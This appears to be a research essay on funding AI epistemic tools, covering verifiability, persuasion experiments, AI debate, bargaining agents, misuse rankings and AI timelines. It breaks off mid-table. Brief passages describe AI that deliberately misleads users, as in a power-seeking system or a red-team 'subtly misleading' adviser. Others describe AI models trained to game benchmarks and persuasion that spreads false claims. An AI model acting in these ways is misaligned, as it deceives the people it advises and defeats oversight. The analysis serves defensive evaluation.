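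Two of Forethought's 2025 sketches would suit this work. One of them, *provenance tracing*, would break a document into separate claims, trace each through its citations to the original evidence, and show how reliable each link looks. It would also detect circular citations. For example, it could find that ten news articles and three government briefings that describe a model as safe all rely on one paragraph by the company that made it.

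*Reliability tracking* would collect a person's or organisation's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score how accurate the claims and predictions were and how well the promises were kept. Forethought says that company heads can mislead people about AI capabilities because the hype fades before anyone holds them to account. Promises may be the easiest to score. If a company said it would publish test results before each release, anyone can compare the publication and release dates. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, so a funder could cheaply assess every major AI company.

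Other obstacles are harder to remove. Vague statements are hard to score, and the people with the worst records have the most reason to discredit the tool, build a rival or sue. A company might also respond by making fewer promises or deleting old ones. Forethought suggests publishing the full method and recording deletions. Its greatest concern about tools that track misinformation is trust lock-in, which is another reason to let outsiders audit them.

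A funder could begin with a benchmark of 300 claims from published safety reports, including many that are slanted or lack public evidence. Specialists would label each claim and mark the passage that justifies the label. If two specialists each spent two hours on every claim at $100 an hour, the labels would cost $120,000. As with unsupported citations, the market is unlikely to do this work, because few customers will notice whether a model can spot a carefully worded omission in its own developer's report.

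Even a very good tool could not check whether a company's unpublished test results were real. That would require access to the company's records, as in the AI inspections that could support a pause. A regulator could still use the tool to decide which records to ask for, because each "not enough evidence" verdict would identify a claim the company had asked people to take on trust.

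## Are the easiest tools to verify the least neglected?

AI tends to improve fastest at tasks that a computer can check automatically. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Mathematics and coding suit this method because a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this method as the main new stage of training to emerge in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

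A clear score also attracts money, because investors and customers can see when one forecasting system overtakes another. It is much harder to show that one argument map informed a board better than another would have, so a company that builds better maps will struggle to charge more for them.

Funders may therefore add little to what investors are already doing if they back a tool with a good score. If they choose a tool without one, they may pay for years of work and never find out whether it achieved anything.

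### What will the industry solve anyway?

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests avoiding redundant work by asking whether an improvement is *durable*, meaning that it will still matter in a few years. It may not be, because more computing power may solve the problem by default, just as it has often allowed general methods to overtake AI systems that relied on their designers' knowledge of a subject (the *bitter lesson*). Or companies may have such strong incentives to solve the problem that they will do it better, as with AI agents that carry out long tasks.

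By this test, a forecasting program with a fixed sequence of steps is a poor investment. Finnveden expects future systems to move back and forth between considerations, using base rates when those help. He prefers programs that write forecasting questions and later look up the answers, because developers can run them with extra computing power to produce more training data. He also favours experiments that test which arguments help people reach the truth when answers are hard to check. He is less keen on tools that find and combine medical trials, because even a perfect one would do little for strategic thinking about AI.

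The test depends on guesses about what other people will build, which go out of date. In 2024 Finnveden worried that models were not quite good enough to easily write and resolve forecasting questions. ForecastBench now gets half its questions from software, so a funder would have to ask what another question-writing program would add. Short-lived projects can also be worthwhile, because the people who work on them learn skills they can use on later models, and an early demonstration may persuade AI companies to invest.

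A durable tool can still do harm. If nobody can see its errors, it will mislead people for longer.

### When a tool improves at the wrong thing

Poor ground truth may only limit how good developers can make a tool. Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that most tools can become fairly useful anyway, because the underlying models generally make sensible judgements. Epistemic misalignment becomes a danger when developers can greatly improve a tool but aim at the wrong target. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people try to maximise it.

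Suppose a company trains an argument-mapping tool on users' answers to the question "Did this map make the issue clearer?" A map with two simple reasons on each side will probably score better than one with eleven interconnected reasons, so training favours simple maps. If the decision depends on something a simple map leaves out, such as whether two safeguards could fail together, users may like each new version more while learning less from it. The company couldn't detect this from user satisfaction scores, because they would also rise if the tool were improving.

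Forethought worries most about this in conceptual research, where people can mistake a satisfying answer for one that clarifies the question. It fears that, at worst, people could hand over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat digital minds that are. It worries less about forecasting, except at very long range. In tools that track misinformation, it sees a danger of *trust lock-in*. Because adoption and trust reinforce each other, people could keep relying on an early tool that doesn't deserve their trust.

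Human experts could grade a tool's work, but their time becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over other parts of development. AI judges are cheap, but someone has to check them too, and later systems may magnify their small errors. Such errors can mislead people even if the tool has no aims of its own, and a power-seeking AI system could also mislead them deliberately whenever they couldn't check its answers. Forethought admits that it has no clear picture of the solutions.

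### Why mathematics and not philosophy?

Wei Dai thinks AI is already developing unevenly. In a LessWrong comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, he wrote that AI can become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding because developers can give it plenty of data or feedback, but that it lags in philosophy and long-term strategy, where they can't. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that AI might slow progress in philosophy and strategy if it is better at convincing people of plausible ideas than at finding correct ones.

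The post's author replied that there were three ways to improve matters: reduce how much data AI needs, collect examples of good reasoning about vague questions, or build scaffolding that gets better reasoning out of existing models. Dai had already pointed out that the first approach has a drawback, since an AI that could learn as much as people do from as little data would probably be more capable at everything.

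The Substack essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* takes Dai's complaint further by suggesting that training on verifiable rewards may damage open-ended thinking. A model that gets no reward for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" learns to guess. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Both models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this kind of training. The essay's writer knew of no test comparing how well a model does philosophical work at different stages of its training.

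Others expect the gap to close. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that AI has gained new skills quickly in recent years, so there is no strong reason to assume it will stay bad at strategic planning. Dai himself has suggested that philosophy and strategy could speed up more than science, because they don't have to wait for experiments. Science can also be hard to score. Dwarkesh Patel's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that verifying a theory can take decades or even centuries, and that the better theory often makes worse predictions at first.

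Dai is probably right that the largest gains so far have come in fields with clear scores. But people would notice gains in those fields first even if AI were improving equally everywhere. Nobody has a good measure of progress in philosophy, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent gap between fields is real.

### How much harm does a hidden failure do?

A simple formula can help a funder choose between a tool that is easy to verify and one that is neglected:

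value = months gained × (p − (1 − p)h)

Here p is the chance that the improvement is real, and h is the harm done by an undetected failure, relative to the good done by a real improvement. If h is 0.1, each month with a failed tool does a tenth as much harm as a month with a working tool does good. Take two invented projects:

| | Forecasting tool | Argument tool |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained | 2 | 12 |
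| Chance that the improvement is real (p) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Value if h = 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Value if h = 0.1 | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| Value if h = 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |

If failures are harmless, the argument tool is the better project because it gains six times as many months. But it fails four times out of five, so its value drops quickly as h rises. The two projects are equally good when h is about 0.064. When h is above 0.25, the argument tool does more harm than good on average, while the forecasting tool remains worthwhile until h reaches 9.

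The right value of h depends on how people use the tool. If two sisters read a bad argument map and then call a surveyor anyway, they lose a few minutes. If a minister relies on one when deciding whether to license a dangerous AI model, the harm could exceed the benefit of a good map, which would put h above 1. A funder could therefore start with users who will check the tool's advice against something else.

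The formula treats a month of either tool as equally valuable. If argument tools mattered twice as much to decisions about AI, the argument tool would be worth 2.88 at h = 0.1, again more than the other tool. The formula also counts harm only for the length of the head start, but trust lock-in could make the harm last longer. If people relied on the failed argument tool for 60 months, its expected value would be 12 × 0.2 − 60 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −2.4.

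### Do the six tools fit the pattern?

They fit it only loosely, because each kind of tool does several jobs, and some of those jobs are much easier to verify than others:

| | Many builders or paying customers | Few builders or paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to verify | Forecasts a few months ahead; supplier negotiations; checks of simple factual claims | Inspection of AI training runs; checks that sources support claims; popularity of group statements |
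| Harder to verify | General research reports | Crux finding; forecasts of AI years ahead; checks for omissions in safety reports |

AI inspection is the clearest exception, because an inspector can be tested quickly on hidden training runs, but few customers will pay for an inspector. Citation checks are also easy to verify, yet companies lose few customers over unsupported claims. People can vote on a consensus tool's statements almost immediately, but many of the councils that might use such tools have little money.

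General research reports are the opposite case, because they are hard to verify but the field is crowded. This combination is the most likely to produce epistemic misalignment, since developers have plenty of money to spend on improving the wrong thing.

Nine or ten jobs are too few to establish a correlation, and others might sort them differently. But the exceptions suggest that investment in a tool depends more on whether someone will pay for it than on how easy it is to verify. A good score attracts money when it shows customers that they are getting something they want.

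A funder may therefore be able to find work that is both neglected and easy to verify. Suppose a project would bring a good AI inspector forward by 12 months, with a 70% chance that the improvement is real. An inspector that misses cheating could do a lot of damage, so let h be 1. The project would still be worth 12 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4.8, more than either tool in the first example. These numbers are invented too, but inspection is one of the few jobs where a funder could estimate p by running a test.

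### Practising on questions that have answers

When a question has no answer yet, developers can practise on similar questions that do. Finnveden suggests using forecasts of the next 1 to 12 months to test methods for longer ones. Researchers would tell AI systems to use different strategies, confirm that they did, and see which strategies produced the most accurate forecasts. People could then apply the lessons to questions about the next ten years.

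He wants these lessons in a form that people can understand. A person could judge, for example, whether a finding that arguments from analogy usually do badly should also hold for long-range forecasts. A 100,000-word set of instructions that improves accuracy for no obvious reason would be much harder to trust on a new kind of question.

Finnveden also proposes a test in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can. If people who take its advice make terrible forecasts and don't notice anything wrong, they should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the next ten years as well.

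Testing a system on past events would provide answers sooner, but later information can leak in through the sources it reads as well as through its training data. A news article from March may contain a correction from June that reveals the result. Halawi and colleagues, whose work Finnveden cites, dealt with this by using only a few websites with reliable dates, so their system couldn't use most of the web.

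All of these methods assume that what works on the practice questions will work on the real ones. That is plausible for election forecasts one year and five years ahead, but much less certain for advanced AI, since forecasters who did well on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Can two AIs expose each other's mistakes?

In an *AI debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. A judge who couldn't find a false claim alone may recognise it once the other AI points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI defends an assigned answer, right or wrong.

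*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with human judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from the AI:

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

This is good evidence that an opponent helps, although judges who heard a debate were still wrong about three claims in ten. Consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. That is worrying because someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually hears from only one AI.

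Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate made AI judges more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The judge also had to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Such checking is easy in coding, where a critic can supply an input that makes the program fail, but a critic in a dispute about AI policy will rarely have such decisive evidence.

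*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either accurate or mistaken beliefs before it judged two kinds of debate. Debate reinforced whatever the model already believed. Its accuracy rose by 2.0 and 7.6 percentage points when those beliefs were accurate, and fell by 5.1 and 9.1 points when they were mistaken. By the end, debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in accuracy. Debate may therefore reinforce an AI judge's initial mistake, which is the problem Forethought fears when AI systems check one another.

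These experiments all used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Philosophy and strategy would be harder. If every argument has three possible replies, the fifth round of replies contains 243 arguments, and a debate follows only a few paths through them. Dai notes that philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach very different conclusions, and that AI could produce more arguments than anyone has time to read.

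Present evidence supports funding debate as a way to help human judges with factual disputes, but it doesn't yet justify trusting an argument tool that people can check only through debate.

### Paying for the test

Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publicly evaluate epistemic tools instead of building their own. Evaluation may be cheaper, and it would give larger companies a reason to improve their tools. It also does well on Finnveden's durability test, because researchers can reuse a good benchmark on successive generations of models.

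In the example with h = 0.1, a test that caught half of the failures before anyone relied on them would raise the argument tool's value from 1.44 to 12 × (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.92, putting it ahead of the forecasting tool. But if the test also rejected a quarter of the real improvements, the value would fall to 12 × (0.15 − 0.04) = 1.32, which is worse than with no test. This flawed test becomes worthwhile when failures do more harm. At h = 0.25, it would raise the argument tool's value from 0 to 0.6.

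One way to test an argument tool is to measure what its users learn. Finnveden suggests asking people questions about a subject after they have discussed related topics with an AI. If they do worse than people who had no discussion, the AI may be misleading them, even if they enjoyed the conversation and felt better informed. Evaluators can run this test without checking the tool's advice, as long as they know the answers to the questions.

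Experts could also grade an AI's reasoning without agreeing on the conclusion. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* proposes that philosophers check whether a model considers alternatives, keeps track of its uncertainty and notices false premises. For example, if someone asks why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, the model should point out that he didn't. An AI judge would cost less than philosophers, but training a model to score well with that judge would shift the model towards the judge's opinions.

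It makes sense to collect these human judgements early, because more computing power won't speed them up. A funder could pay philosophers to grade a few hundred answers, then publish only some of the questions. If a company's next model improved much more on the published questions than on the secret ones, the company would probably have trained it to pass the test.

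## Which tools do most harm when misused?

An accurate tool can still do harm if someone uses it against other people. The amount of harm depends on how bad the worst case is, who gains from having the tool when others don't, whether the victims can tell what is happening, and whether having the same tool would protect them. Experiments have shown some of these harms, but others are conjectures, partly because testing the worst ones would be unethical.

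### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence of possible misuse concerns persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

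Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent evidence made more of them but changed no more minds. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that makes many claims runs out of good ones.

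This kind of persuasion doesn't require the largest models. The team trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change a person's mind. When this version chose the replies of a small, freely available model, the small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

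*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, compared newer models with skilled people. Its four experiments tested persuasion on 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000.

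| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, while the others pool several experiments.)

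The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (r = 0.05).

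In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. An earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), found that AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign real petitions. It found no evidence that the AI's effects on opinions and actions were correlated, so a regulator who tracked only opinions might miss a campaign that changed people's actions.

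Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the 2026 team surveyed participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Even a temporary effect could do harm, because a manipulator may need a minister to stay persuaded only until a vote. Participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes, and people outside a study may stop much sooner. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

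### Does helping people reason differ from winning them over?

An argument tool is supposed to help users find good arguments, whatever conclusion they support, while a persuasive AI starts with the conclusion. The two can look the same to a user talking with them, since both supply facts that seem relevant.

User ratings won't separate misleading tools from truthful ones either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the AI's arguments for conspiracy theories 4.1 out of 5 on average and its arguments against them 3.8, although the theories were overwhelmingly false. People's trust in AI also rose more when it had argued for the theory. A company that chose between the two versions by user satisfaction would have kept the one that promoted conspiracy theories.

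A better test would use questions with known answers and randomly assign the tool a side to argue. If it moves people as far towards false answers as towards true ones, it is a persuader. But its owner could make it mislead people on only one topic, such as whether to regulate the owner, and tests on other topics would miss this.

Users may also lose control of a tool that argues on their behalf. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about politics, then gave them AI versions to edit. Writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. On a 100-point scale, readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want to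 seem more extreme. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier work in which an opinionated writing assistant also changed what its users believed, often without their noticing.

A crux finder could also be misused because it asks people what would change their minds, and a lobbyist would want an official's answers. The evidence is mixed on how much such information helps someone persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effect in the 2025 experiments with a study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In one of the 2025 tests, the AI read each participant's explanation of their view, which is close to what a crux finder would collect. Even this added less than a point, though a long interview about someone's private goals could reveal much more.

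The two kinds of tool differ mostly in what the owner rewards and who chooses the conclusion, neither of which users can see.

### Who profits from a private forecast?

A forecast is worth more to traders if nobody else has it. The people they trade against lose money, but usually only a little each. The larger worry is that the advantage could grow. Forethought calls this *epistemic power concentration*, in which whoever has the best tools turns better information into money or political influence, then uses that to stay ahead. If two funds start equal and one earns 20% a year while the other earns 5%, the first will be almost four times as rich after ten years.

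This is still a conjecture, and competition makes it less likely. If ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, an exclusive lead won't last long.

A private forecast could do more damage in a military dispute. If a secret forecast makes one state far more confident of winning than its rival expects, there may be no settlement that both prefer to war, as in Fearon's theory. Wide access to the forecast would help protect the victim, but a government is unlikely to share a forecast based on its spies' reports.

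A trusted forecast can also make itself come true. Suppose two AI companies have agreed to pause, and each will resume training if it thinks the other probably will. If a forecaster they both trust gives a 10% chance that the pause will collapse, the pause will probably hold. If the forecaster says 90%, both companies resume and the pause collapses. Either forecast would score well, so a track record wouldn't expose someone who published the 90% forecast in order to end the pause. Forethought thinks AI forecasters would have to be very trusted before this became a serious problem, which leaves time to prepare.

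### Bad bargains, secret deals and threats

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was about even). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people with the weaker model couldn't close the gap that way. This was a small trial among one company's staff, but it documents a harm that victims don't notice. Giving both sides the same model should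 remove most of the harm.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose the eighty households with a shared courtyard earn £8,000 a year by renting out a storeroom, or £100 each. Forty-one of them could vote to split the money among themselves and get £195 each. Nobody is likely to organise this by knocking on doors, but an AI agent could ask every household in an evening. The other 39 could use the same tool to offer two of the plotters £250 each to switch sides, which would leave £192 for each of the 39. Wide access therefore makes such a plot unstable, unless the 41 have made a binding agreement.

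Companies could use similar methods to fix prices. A sealed environment that deletes the records of failed negotiations protects an inventor's idea, but it would also destroy evidence of an illegal offer. *Project Deal* was not designed to look for collusion, so it provides little evidence of how readily agents would take part.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort. Suppose one state demands 30 from another and threatens an attack in which the victim would lose 100 and the attacker 20. The victim can refuse, because the attacker would only lose 20 by attacking after a refusal. But if the attacker has handed the decision to a system that will strike automatically after a refusal and can't be recalled, the victim is better off handing over the 30 than losing 100.

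The victim could use the same technology to bind itself never to pay, but this works only if the attacker learns of it before making its own commitment. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit at about the same time, the system carries out an attack that neither wanted. Wide access to the technology makes this worst case more likely. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that humanity could bind itself to important choices before it is wise enough to make them. These dangers are conjectures, but either could be far worse than a bad price for a bike.

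### When a fact-checker has an agenda

A fact-checker can mislead people even if all its verdicts are correct. Suppose two parties each make 100 false claims, and the checker examines 80 from one party and 20 from the other. Readers will think the first party lies four times as often.

Forethought's main worry about such tools is trust lock-in. It could begin when someone builds a checker that looks neutral but serves a political aim. More probably, a mediocre product becomes popular early, and commercial incentives lead its developer to make it recommend itself over its rivals. Criticism may then have little effect, since readers can ask the same checker whether the criticism is true.

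Responsible builders have some advantage today, because a good checker needs editorial judgement and expert knowledge. Forethought expects that advantage to shrink as AI takes over development and computing power matters more. It doesn't conclude that careful builders should wait. Some tool will come first anyway, and if the people who worry about lock-in hold back, someone less careful may build it.

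Governments could also order platforms to hide whatever an official checker labels false. An automated checker could examine every post, and readers wouldn't know what they had missed. Even if a checker's operators are honest, outsiders could cause it to make mistakes by planting false evidence. For example, someone could publish the flooded airport photograph on a fake local news site to make it pass as new. It is unclear how often such attacks would succeed, or how much AI checkers would add to existing censorship.

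### Faking agreement

A consensus tool is useful to a manipulator because people may accept a policy more readily if they think their neighbours support it. Sponsors can choose the question, leave out awkward statements or stop the process once they like the result. Fake participants could do even more harm, and bridging may give them more influence than they would have in an ordinary vote.

Take the town with an opinion group of 800 people and another of 100. Statement A was popular only with the large group, and statement B was acceptable to both. Now suppose someone adds 100 fake accounts that vote like the small group on everything else, so that the software places them there. They then vote for A and against B:

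| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging score before | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Bridging score after | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Overall agreement before | 82% | 64% |
| Overall agreement after | 84% | 58% |

The fake accounts barely change A's overall support, but they reverse the order of the bridging scores. They impersonate the minority, making it appear to accept the policy it opposed. The table assumes that the groups otherwise stay the same and shows only that the formula is vulnerable. Identity checks would stop most fake accounts, though they might also frighten away people who need anonymity to speak freely.

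### Research synthesis and weapons

Someone planning a mass-casualty weapon could use a research synthesis tool to combine scattered findings. The victims would probably not know until too late, and having the same tool would do little to protect them. If tools are ranked only by their worst case, research synthesis could therefore be the most harmful.

It is much less clear how much a specialised tool would add. General-purpose models can also search and combine papers, so the extra danger would come mainly from a tool with weaker safeguards or access to restricted documents. Tests such as those of otto-SR and *TaxoBench* measured how many relevant studies a system found, but not which requests it would refuse. Builders could restrict dangerous subjects and test the restrictions before release, but users can remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model.

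### What can designers do?

The easiest defence is to warn people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the AI's effect on participants' political views by about 48%, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Telling people which way the AI would push them made no detectable difference. The study has not been peer reviewed, and it measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

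Warnings can also appear during a conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that alerts shown at the moment of possible manipulation made people less likely to comply, even though those people rarely flagged the manipulation themselves. But when Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI could make their opinions seem more extreme, the writers didn't edit more or like the AI's text less. People may be more wary of an AI that argues with them than of one that agrees with them. A manipulator won't display a warning, so it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a browser or a messaging app.

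Safeguards in the model can do more if the person misusing it can't remove them. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The researchers also reversed the harm by telling participants that the AI had misled them and correcting its false claims, but nobody would do that for the victims of a secret campaign.

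Forethought supports *open audit*, in which outsiders can inspect how a tool works and use its records to settle disputes about it. For example, a complete log would reveal if a fact-checking tool had examined 80 claims from one party and 20 from the other. But the log could also show attackers which websites the tool relies on. An owner could also publish one version of the tool while using another in private.

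Equal access helps most in ordinary bargaining and when two sides need to agree on a forecast. It helps much less against weapons or automatic threats. Even when two political campaigns use the same model, both depend on its supplier, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the supplier could decide which positions the model will argue for.

Independent evaluators could look for this by running thousands of conversations from ordinary accounts, with extra attention to topics that affect the supplier's interests. They would need funding that doesn't come from the supplier. They also can't test a private tool they don't know exists, and a government or criminal group would probably run the most harmful tools in secret.

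### From most to least dangerous

| Tool | Who gains from exclusive access | Can victims see the misuse? | Does wide access protect them? | Worst case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Argument tools | Campaigns, lobbyists, model suppliers | Rarely | Partly | Leaders or voters misled on a critical decision | Persuasion documented in large experiments |
| 2. Negotiation tools | Stronger bargainers, small cliques | Threats yes, bad deals rarely | From bad deals, but not from threats | Extortion between states, or lasting rule by a clique | Bad deals documented in a small trial, the rest conjectured |
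| 3. Fact-checkers | Owners and governments | Rarely | Little, if everyone trusts the same one | A society that can't correct its errors | Mostly conjectured |
| 4. Research synthesis | Weapon makers, though they don't need exclusivity | Usually too late | Very little | Mass deaths | Conjectured, with little known about the added risk |
| 5. Forecasting | Traders and armed forces | Rarely | Often | A war or a collapsed agreement | Trading use documented, wider harm conjectured |
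| 6. Consensus tools | Sponsors of a policy | Sometimes | Partly, with identity checks | A harmful policy that looks popular | Conjectured |

Argument tools rank first for harm because the evidence is strong, misuse takes few resources and the victims rarely notice. Their place above forecasting and consensus tools is fairly secure. The positions of negotiation and research synthesis tools are much less certain because they depend on disasters that nobody has observed. Someone who sees even a small chance that automatic threats could start a nuclear war should put negotiation tools first.

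A funder may also rank the tools differently, because a new argument map adds little to what a manipulator can already do with an ordinary chatbot. Systems that can bind a state to carry out a threat would add more danger. A funder could support tools that search for bargains or inspect compliance, but refuse to fund automatic punishment.

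## How do AI timelines and takeoff speed change the order?

A tool helps with a decision only if the decision-makers already use it. The time a funder has to get a tool into use depends partly on *timelines*, which are estimates of when AI will reach a milestone such as automating AI research, and partly on *takeoff speed*, which is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI systems do much of that research. These can vary separately. For example, AI could automate research in 2028 and then take ten years to become far more capable than people, or it could automate research in 2045 and take only six months. A short timeline limits what people can finish before AI automates research, and a fast takeoff limits what they can still do after that.

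### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts several times a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, forecast when there would be an *automated coder*, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

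*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives an even earlier date for a harder milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect it in 2027. They moved their dates after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

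The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different event. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AI can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 | Authors differed on whether to allow for slowdowns |
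| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outperforms professionals | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |

Averaging these dates would be a mistake. The institute's median expert also gave only an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%.

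There are reasons to doubt both groups. The institute's experts expected AI to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. On the other side, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real work inside AI companies, AI reaches the same reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates are 33 times the OpenAI figure. AI would close that gap in about 20 months if task lengths doubled every four months, but Naam finds that they have grown much more slowly on real work.

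### Two tools and three dates

Suppose a funder starts two projects in December 2026. A public tool for checking AI companies' safety reports takes 12 months to build and 24 months to win enough users, so it is in use by December 2029. A forecasting tool built inside an AI lab takes 6 months to build and 6 months for staff to adopt, so it is in use by December 2027.

| Automated coding arrives | Laboratory tool | Public tool |
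|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 6 months early | 18 months late |
| Mid-2030 | 30 months early | 6 months early |
| 2040s | At least 12 years early | At least 10 years early |

The 2040s are a sceptical estimate for automated coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one uncertain assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, whether growth in task length will itself speed up, can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. METR thinks a model shouldn't depend so heavily on one assumption.

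If the November forecast is right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, both tools will be late. The laboratory will have just finished building its forecaster, and hardly anyone will be using it.

Automated coding is only a rough deadline, because people will keep making important decisions afterwards. If takeoff lasts three years from mid-2028, the public tool will still be useful for the last 18 months of it.

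### When AI builds the tools

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that building a tool will take less time in 2028 than it does now, which the example doesn't account for. As AI takes over design, programming and experiments, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Progress will then depend less on engineering and more on computing power, adoption and ground truth.

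Suppose AI makes building ten times faster but people adopt tools no faster than before:

| | Lead time now | Lead time with AI builders |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tool | 6 + 6 = 12 months | 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 months |
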